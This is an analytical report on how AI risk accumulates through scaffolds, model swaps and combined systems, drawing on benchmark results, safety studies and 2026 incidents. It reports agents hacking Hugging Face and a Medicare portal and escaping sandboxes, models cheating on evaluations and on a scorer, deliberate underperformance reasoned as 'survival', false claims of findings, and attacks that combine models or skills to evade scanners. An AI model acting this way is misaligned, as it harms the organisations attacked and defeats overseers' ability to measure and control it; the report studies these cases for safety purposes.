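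Somebody also has to be in charge of the whole system. A company can restrict the agents it runs but has much less control over other people's agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) treats these as separate settings, one where people lock down what the agents may do and one where general-purpose agents operate under "polycentric governance", with several centres of authority. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitored markets for agents, partly so that somebody could enforce common rules there. They acknowledge that these markets are more valuable the more they affect the real world, but that every connection to it could let harm out. Whoever controls the market would also have a great deal of power, and a group of AI agents might try to take over the market.

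So the advantage is real when one organisation can see all the parts and has authority over them. Otherwise, splitting a system into parts may mostly spread responsibility for it across organisations.

### Whether the model matters more than the software around it

A more basic objection is that most of the danger comes from the model. Even the best memory and tools won't enable a poor model to break into a bank. In the table, the coding assistant's abilities came from five changes of similar size, but a new model could easily have taken the assistant from 90% to 99% in one step. The company would then know exactly when its product became more capable, and the developer could have tested the model before releasing it.

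Developments since Drexler's report strengthen this objection. He described a large number of specialised components, but many products now adapt the same few general-purpose models with instructions and tools. As models improve, they can also do things that once needed separate software, such as planning a long task or checking their own work. A sufficiently capable model might write its own connecting software and find its own tools, so that a developer could learn most of what mattered by testing the model alone.

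How far this view is true depends on how much more a given model can do when people change only the parts around it, which experiments on combined systems can help to measure. Even if nearly all the ability comes from the model, the risk need not arise at release, because customers usually decide what the model can access, and its developer may know nothing about those decisions.

Swapping a component may be more dangerous when the new model is better. Suppose a bank lets its assistant make payments in 2026, when the assistant makes so many mistakes that a clerk has to check every payment. In 2027, the bank replaces the model with a much more capable one and leaves the permissions as they were. The clerk finds fewer mistakes and starts to check less carefully. The new model then has access that the bank judged acceptable for a weaker one, and the clerk's checks are a weaker safeguard because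 they worked mainly when people expected errors.

If 1,000 companies replace the old model in their assistants with the new one over a year, a single release leads to 1,000 separate occasions on which the new model gains access to a company's systems. Some companies will have given their assistants very little access, and for them the new model may be no more dangerous than the old one. Even if the developer tests the model before release, it may still not know which of the other companies have connected it to systems where it could do serious harm.

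## What tests and incidents show about combined systems

Researchers can find out how much of a composite system's ability comes from its newest model, and how much from everything around it, by changing one part and keeping the rest the same. Some have put one model into different scaffolds (also called harnesses), the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Others have tried several models in the same system, or compared successive models on the same test.

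### One model in two scaffolds

ARC Prize is a foundation that publishes tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. In its ARC-AGI-3 test, a model plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two scaffolds. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

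The standard scaffold works the same way for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter scaffold uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. Astra got its two best scores at different settings for how much reasoning it does, so comparing the scaffolds at the same setting is fairer.

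| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapter scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard scaffold and maximum effort. At high effort, the whole test cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $41,000 without it, so a customer would have good reason to use the adapter.

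OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to keep working out the same game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself and benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this result.

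The adapter may add nothing to the model, and the standard scaffold may only take away memory the model normally has. If so, the low scores are more worrying. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, so its customers had a more capable system than the one officially scored. A safety team that tested for dangerous abilities with a plain scaffold could underestimate them in the same way, which would matter more than underestimating a model's skill at puzzle games.

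These results support the claim that a product's ability can change a lot while its model stays the same, but they don't show that the change is gradual. At low effort, changing the scaffold raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98%, and an engineer could make such a change in an afternoon. Tests before and after would show a jump on a specific date.

The size of the effect probably also depends on the task. Memory matters in a long game, so a scaffold that improves it should help a great deal there, but it might make no difference on a single short question. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

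In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and check those predictions against what happened. For harder games, it built small software libraries. This supports the objection that a capable enough model can make much of its own scaffold. A list of a product's components could also be out of date by the end of its first task, even if its owner has replaced nothing.

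### Several models in one system

ARC-AGI-2 is an older test in which a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In February 2026, ARC Prize announced that a system built by Johan Land, an independent researcher, had scored 72.9%, the highest verified result at the time. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how he combined models from three companies.

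| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's combination | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 alone (OpenAI) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone (Google) | 31% | not given |

The score for Gemini comes from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). ARC Prize had reported 54.0% as the score of Gemini inside a scaffold made by the company Poetiq, but Land calls it a "standalone" score when he compares it with his own system's. A scaffold alone had therefore already added 23 percentage points to the score of one of the models.

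Land's system makes up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle, some from a text version of the grids, some from an image and some by writing a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and choose two answers, the number the test allows. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the 29 attempts, Gemini seven and Claude one, so most of the system is one model used many times. The system costs about 20 times as much per task as GPT-5.2 alone.

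Land never tested the system with one of its models removed, because a full run cost about $2,400. His results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from using different models and how much from making more attempts. He also ran the final system only once on each set of puzzles, though a gap of 20 points on 120 tasks is too large to explain by luck.

Of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles, the judges found the correct answer to seven that a simple majority vote would have missed. For one grid, all 29 attempts were wrong, and a judge put together the right answer from parts of several. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for cases like this, where a group can do a task that none of its members can. But it happened only once, and a thirtieth attempt by a single model might also have succeeded.

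Adding parts often made the system worse. Land tried a first stage that gave hints, a stage that identified objects before looking for the rule, and detailed instructions about how to reason. All three led the models to try a narrower range of ideas. A panel of three different models also judged less well than three copies of GPT-5.2. Land kept the changes that helped and dropped the rest, as most product owners would. This selection is a good reason to expect a system's ability to rise over time, even if half of all proposed changes are bad. It is a reason to expect safety to rise too only if the owner also tests for safety.

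Combined systems were common by 2025. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes that year's main theme as the "refinement loop", in which software repeatedly improves an answer using feedback. Earlier, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the tools, prompts, agent software and extra training that developers add to a model after its main training. It compared these improvements by estimating how much more computing power the main training would have needed to get the same result.

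One example in the review by Davidson and his colleagues is Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on some tests, although OpenAI had used about 20 times as much computing power to train GPT-3. Most of the improvements in the review were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Any extra training they needed usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and his colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in the individual figures, each of which applied only to certain kinds of task.

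They also noticed that many of these methods started to work only once models were large enough. A new model can therefore make existing parts more useful. Developers also build the benefits of successful scaffolds into later models. For example, they now train models to work through a problem step by step, which users often had to ask for in 2023.

Land expected newer models to catch up with his system, and they did. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Land had submitted his system in December 2025, so it was at most about seven months ahead of single models. Even that short lead matters for safety, because anyone who tested only single models in December would have thought this level of ability was still some way off, when one person had already reached it with commercially available models.

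### Jumps from one model to the next

The best evidence that the model matters most comes from successive models on the same test. In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. About six weeks later, OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, where Astra scored 54.8%, so the gap is a little smaller than it looks. The two models also come from different companies, so the gap doesn't measure one developer's progress, but OpenAI's own models improved even more. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

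Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as The Next Web admits it did. Those scores differ in both the model and the scaffold. Separating the two effects requires four scores, but the fourth, Sol's score with the adapter, isn't available for the private games that ARC Prize uses for its official results. If OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9 on those games, as they did on the public ones, it would be about 22%.

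| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapter scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 22% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The highest score is about 91 points above the lowest. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and then changing the scaffold adds 36. Changing the scaffold first adds only about 15, and then changing the model adds 76. So the model accounts for between 60% and 84% of the improvement, depending on the order. Neither order is more correct, because each part makes the other more useful. The estimate is rough, but on this test the new model clearly mattered more than the new scaffold, though the scaffold still mattered a lot.

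A second example is a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which uses a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from the same company, completed the whole attack. Hacking is much closer to real danger than solving puzzle games is, and the ability to complete this attack appeared with a new model.

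However, comparing one model's average number of completed steps with another model's complete attack can make the gap look larger than it is. If the steps worked as in the coding assistant example, a model that averaged 16 steps would get each step right about 95% of the time and finish about one attempt in five. At 98% per step, it would finish about half. Some of the gap could therefore come from a modest improvement in reliability, although Opus 4.6 may instead have got stuck at one hard step that Mythos could do.

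Something similar may have happened on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize noticed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so a small gain in understanding could raise the score on a game from almost nothing to nearly full marks. The jumps between generations are therefore good evidence that important changes in a system's abilities often arrive with a new model, on a date its developer knows, but weak evidence that the underlying progress was sudden.

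### Parts that pass their checks and cause harm together

The tests so far measure how capable combinations are, but two studies tested directly whether combinations of parts that seem safe can do harm. In the older study, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tried to get models to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models, could write such programs but refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, rarely refused but usually couldn't write them.

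Using both models together succeeded in 42.7% of cases, while Claude alone never succeeded and Llama alone succeeded in at most 3.3%. Having each model go through the same stages alone hardly helped, which suggests that the gain came from having two models.

This was one of the study's most striking pairs. Llama 2 13B, an even weaker model, went from 0% alone to only 4% with Claude. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B already succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, so it is hard to call them safe, and Claude raised Mixtral's rate by only six points. GPT-4 judged all the programs, and no security expert checked the results. The study shows that the effect can be large, but its models are long out of date. The effect may differ with today's models, which may be better at recognising what a request is for.

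In this study, an outsider made the system dangerous without either developer changing anything, and either developer could have tested its own model thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing a model together with other available models, since any new release might make an old model more dangerous. Their own figures give limited support to that concern, because Llama 2 70B did nearly as well with the weakest Claude 3 model (39.0%) as with the strongest.

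The newer study more closely resembles the case of the product that its owner changes part by part. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and software that people download to teach an AI agent a particular job. They collected 4,000 from public marketplaces. For each of eight kinds of harm, such as leaking passwords or destroying files, they chose 70 pairs of skills that together had the abilities needed to cause that harm. An agent then used each pair in an isolated environment. They counted a success only if the harm happened in that environment, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

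About 98% of the single skills had passed each of three security scanners. When the agent's instructions mentioned only the harmless task, 17.0% of the chosen pairs (95 of 560) still caused the harm. With instructions that helped connect the two skills, the rate was 27.9% for an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% for one using GPT-4o mini, an older model. Nobody had altered these skills. When the researchers altered both skills in a pair to make the harm more likely, the rates with the same instructions rose to 73.8% and 32.1%, and each scanner still passed more than 90% of the altered skills.

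These figures test the composition argument better than a theorem does, because they come from real skills and effects. They also show that swapping the model can change the danger. With the same pairs and instructions, DeepSeek's newer model caused harm almost three times as often overall as GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini did more harm in one of the eight categories, so one can't assume that the newer model is always more dangerous.

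The researchers were looking for pairs that could do harm, so the 17% doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into trouble. Random pairs caused harm in 3.1% of cases, or 17 out of 560. Even at that rate, an agent with twenty skills, which make 190 pairs, would have about six pairs that are harmful when used together.

There is reason to doubt the figure, though, because Zhou and colleagues didn't measure the harm from running the agent with each skill by itself in their main experiments. They relied on the scanners, which can miss a bad skill, so some of the harm may have come from one skill alone or from the agent. Their description of the results also seems inconsistent. They call success low when the instructions mention only the harmless task, but report a rate of 52.3% for altered pairs under that condition. The study is good evidence that scanning skills one at a time misses a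 lot of harm, but weaker evidence about how much of that harm comes from combining skills.

Each study compares one part with two, which is a single step, so neither shows danger building up. The skills study adds to the gradual view by suggesting a plausible way for that step to go unnoticed. A user could install one more approved skill without anyone testing it together with the nineteen already installed.

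### Two attacks on real organisations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to try to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic believed the group worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work while people made the main decisions. It said a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The group relied mostly on existing security tools and didn't tell Claude what the work was really for. Claude made mistakes and sometimes claimed to have found things it hadn't.

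In this case, a product that many companies used for ordinary programming became dangerous because of who was using it and what they had connected it to. A developer testing the model alone would have seen only one part of that system. Nobody ran the same campaign with an older model or without the extra tools, so we can't tell how much the model and the tools each contributed. Most of what is known also comes from Anthropic, which had its own reasons to describe the case as it did.

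The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is better documented. It happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three investigators, including Ajeya Cotra, found during six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep them apart, but the agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the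 scoring program to accept their cheating. METR's best explanation is that the agents carried out the attack to find out how that program worked.

In this case, the agents connected themselves into one system. Anyone reading OpenAI's plan for the test would have counted 1,200 separate agents, and a check on any one of them would have missed the most important fact, that it could reach the others. Watching the messages between agents, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, works only if the overseers know which channels exist. The incident also fits poorly with the train-then-deploy picture, because the harm came during a test, when a developer is supposed to be finding out whether a system is safe.

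The investigators could not repeat the week with isolated agents, so it is unclear whether the attack needed 700 agents or whether ten, or one, could have done the same. If most of the agents were copies of the same model, many may have joined because they had the same inclinations, and the model would then explain more of the attack than the combination of agents does. It is also harder to tell which agent did what because, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

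The attack was also fast. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine one week, from 7 to 13 July, and the first cheat took hours. The attack shows that a combination can become dangerous without a release, and too quickly to count as a gradual build-up. It is unclear whether the risk had been rising for months beforehand, because nobody had run the same group of agents under the same conditions in April or May for comparison.

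Finding out whether danger builds up gradually would take a different kind of study, in which researchers run the same tests on one working product after every change for a year or so and keep the old versions. They could then switch each change on and off to see which ones mattered and which mattered only together. A product with five changes, like the coding assistant in the earlier example, has 32 possible versions. At the $2,400 that Land paid for a run, testing all of them would cost about $77,000. That is too much for most independent researchers but a small expense for a company that sells the product, and the company already has the old versions and the logs.

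## Whether anyone can tell when a system has become dangerous

Developers usually check whether a new version of a system is noticeably worse than the one it replaces, but a system can get much worse over a year without ever failing that check.

### Small steps and moving baselines

Suppose a company gives its coding assistant 200 test tasks designed to elicit forbidden behavior, and the first version fails 10% of them. The company approves an update if its failure rate is no more than 2 percentage points above the previous version's. If ten updates in a row each add the full 2 points, the company will approve all of them, and the assistant will end up failing 30% of the tasks.

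The test couldn't detect such small steps anyway. Two versions with the same true failure rate of 10% will usually get slightly different scores by chance. With 200 trials each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or 3 percentage points. At the usual 95% confidence level, the company can't distinguish a difference of less than about 6 points from chance.

| Versions compared | True increase in failures | Chance that the test reveals it |
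|---|---|---|
| First update with the original | 2 points | 9% |
| Fifth update with the original | 10 points | 81% |
| Tenth update with the ninth | 2 points | 6% |
| Tenth update with the original | 20 points | over 99% |

If the company runs fresh trials for each comparison, there is about an even chance that at least one of the ten step-by-step checks raises an alarm. But that chance would be 22% even if the assistant never got worse, so a manager who repeats the test and gets a normal result will probably dismiss the alarm as a fluke. More trials would help, but detecting a 2-point increase 80% of the time takes about 3,800 trials per version.

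Keeping the original version as a fixed baseline, or setting a limit on the failure rate itself, takes far fewer resources. But a fixed baseline shows only how much the assistant has changed, so if the original was dangerous, an assistant that stays the same will always pass.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares a coding model released in February with its predecessor. In one test, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in web applications. The new model succeeded in 90% of attempts and its predecessor in 87%, which OpenAI took as a sign of greater consistency. But each model had only 102 attempts (34 challenges, three times each). If the attempts were independent, even a difference of 8 points could be due to chance.

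A second test used 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and the share that the model completed rose from 53% to 80%. This is less decisive than it looks, because the rise is only from eight attacks to twelve, and an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had completed nine. A model also passes if it succeeds in any one of 16 tries, so one that succeeds on 5% of its tries will pass 56% of the time. OpenAI had better evidence in the details of what the model did. In one scenario, for example, earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them part of the answer, and the new one succeeded without that help.

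Keeping a fixed baseline is harder when the tests change too. Four of the 15 attacks were new in February, and OpenAI had fixed an unintended weakness in another. In July 2025 it had rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles and dropped those that had become trivial. The changes were sensible because a test that every model passes is useless, and OpenAI ran older models on the new attacks for comparison. But it includes only a few recent models in these comparisons, and the main baseline keeps shifting to newer models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, OpenAI named GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

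Outside evaluators also judge new models by how much they differ from earlier ones. In November 2025, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement". It had earlier found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks, and it saw no important change in how OpenAI had built or trained the new model. That was a reasonable judgement about one model, but repeating it for ten models in a row would be a mistake unless someone also checked the total change across all ten.

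Some changes are never tested. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) warned that developers might not assess small updates, and that other people might find ways to get more out of a model already in use. In its invented example, a company lets customers send more requests per hour. Agent software that used to stall a few minutes into each hour becomes practical, many businesses adopt it, and political groups use it to destabilise a small country. The model itself hasn't changed, and nobody would think to run a safety test because of a higher usage limit.

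### How developers have declared thresholds

AI companies have announced on particular dates that a model requires stronger safeguards. In most of these announcements, the company was unsure whether the model had become dangerous, so they don't mark the clear moments that the train-then-deploy picture needs.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections, which make the model harder to steal and harder to use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required them for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that it had not yet shown to be far enough below one. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model had not passed the threshold. A commenter under the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly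 Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The distinction may not matter to users, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to work out when a dangerous ability arrived.

OpenAI sorts abilities into levels, and the top two are High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High without "definitive evidence" that it could do this. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5 a month later. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told reporters much the same about ChatGPT agent (Fortune, 2025).

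GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Sam Altman wrote that it "hits" that level, but Fortune (2026) noted that the company's announcement again said it had no definitive evidence of this. According to the system card, OpenAI had chosen three tests as "canaries". A model has to do well on all three to be High, but doing well on them doesn't prove that it is. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass them all, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

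Tests by an outside firm, Irregular, make that date look less like a turning point. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of simulated network attacks. The previous Codex model succeeded in 68%, but GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, succeeded in 100%. GPT-5.2 Thinking also did slightly better at finding and exploiting weaknesses (80% to 72%) and equally well at avoiding detection. Irregular ran the older models in a different scaffold, which may explain some of these differences. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a harder set that required planning across several stages.

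OpenAI made the most serious declaration in two steps. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. A model at the Critical level can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI now believed Astra met the threshold.

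In between, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then watched it break into a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI had enough evidence to be confident in September, but Astra could have gained the ability in August, or before the tests that first raised the alarm.

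| Date | Model | Level | How sure the developer was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Had not determined whether it was needed |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
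| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Believed it met the threshold |

In five of these six cases, the date is when the developer was no longer sure enough that the old safeguards were adequate for the model. The date therefore depends on the tests as well as the model, and three companies with identical models could announce the same threshold months apart. A cautious company with crude tests can't rule much out, so it will announce early. One with precise tests can wait until the model is much closer to the threshold, and one that trusts bad tests too much will announce late.

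Precaution is supposed to mean declaring a danger early, and a false alarm about biological weapons does much less harm than a missed danger. But OpenAI's announcement does not establish that AI became highly capable at hacking in February 2026.

### How much the measurements leave open

METR's "time horizon" is one of the few measures used to track AI progress over several years. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR estimates it by giving the model more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

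When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol got hold of hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol had cheated.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
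|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If time horizons doubled every four months, the gap between those figures would represent about eighteen months of progress. Two analysts could therefore use the same test results and disagree by that long about when AI had passed some limit in that range.

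None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it skipped, and leaving the attempts out discards data from several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had provided and partly on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and was well short of automating AI research. That is probably the best anyone could have done, but a judgement that relies on the trend is least useful for telling whether a model has departed from it.

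Even without cheating, the estimates are rough. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

Models can also score too low because they decline to answer. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused 30% of the questions and GPT-5.2-Codex almost none, so GPT-5.2 Thinking's score understated what it knew. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. This works for open refusals, but not when a model deliberately gives a wrong answer.

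### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found some signs of deliberate failure when it examined GPT-5.3-Codex. The model sometimes underperformed on questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology or chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases its written reasoning was about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its use. Apollo found low rates of deceptive behaviour overall, but a model that deliberately did badly on the tests that would restrict it could be rated below a threshold it had already passed.

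Apollo could see this because the model wrote its reasoning down, mostly in English. About 0.55% of that text was in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The share is still small, and the foreign words often made sense in context. If it kept growing, though, testers would find it harder to tell whether a model was unable to answer or was choosing not to.

In a related finding, METR reported that Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR still concluded that OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies, because Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour were fairly overt and OpenAI caught them. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It said that settling this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, so a traditional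 test before release would not be enough. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

Ten weeks later OpenAI published the kind of result METR had in mind. It had built tests, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went for those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

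Astra may be better behaved. OpenAI had worked on this problem, and it reports that Astra still solved some of the tasks honestly. But a model that recognised the trap would also have left the targets alone. Someone who thought before the test that real improvement was four times as likely as concealment should still think so afterwards, because either would produce a score of zero. The result is strong evidence against a third possibility, that Astra had Sol's habits and did nothing to hide them. Even if the model didn't recognise the trap, zero attempts in, say, 200 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

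Later events suggest caution about such results. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests did detect this behaviour, which is some evidence that models of this kind don't yet hide everything.

### Harm before release

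A test just before release comes too late if the harm happens during development. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this argument well before the incidents of 2026. A powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, whereas cars and toys mainly endanger customers, so testing them before sale makes sense.

METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Somebody could steal it, employees could misuse it in secret, or it could pursue goals of its own while the company was training or using it. Training is also harder to reverse than release, because a company can withdraw a model from customers, but the model can still be stolen as long as the company keeps it.

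OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a model rated High before the company deploys it, and for a model rated Critical during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. This distinction assumes that a model below Critical can't do much harm inside the company, but several such models did some harm there in the summer of 2026.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian prime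 minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no sign of a wider breach.

The harm was limited, but nobody noticed it for a long time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the Australian agency in charge of the portal on 10 September. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it a day and a half later, and the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government told the public on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

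OpenAI had also given the agent an ordinary assignment, to look something up, so a list of the company's dangerous experiments would not have included this run. The agent had all four ingredients of danger: enough capability, enough access, a willingness to go around an obstacle, and weaker safeguards than a customer's agent. A week after the breach, METR published its evaluation of Sol, which cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a reason for reassurance. The monitoring had caught other incidents, but apparently nobody at OpenAI yet knew about this one.

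Anthropic's models had also caused harm in tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, some as far back as April. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had seen their models hack real organisations or websites during standard pre-release testing. In August, OpenAI reported more cases in which its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute.

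OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research model that existed only inside the company. It says the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the public version was safer than the one in the laboratory. Evaluators often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so a system may be most dangerous while it is being tested.

None of these cases comes close to a catastrophe, and a company that runs billions of agent tasks will have some accidents.

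### Whether the warnings worked

A defender of the present system could reply, with good evidence, that clear warnings did appear and that companies acted on them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the ASL-3 protections, but its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it began preparing them anyway because it expected the next models to come closer to the threshold. The protections were ready when it released Claude Opus 4. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but said it expected its models to reach that level soon. Three months later, one came close enough for the company to apply the stronger safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating ChatGPT agent High without waiting for proof.

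OpenAI responded to Astra faster and gave up more. It published its doubts the day after reaching them and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. After the Hugging Face attack, it also stopped some training for two weeks and held back one very large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links both training decisions to the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. These delays are a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, and they count against the idea that danger will always build up without anybody noticing or caring.

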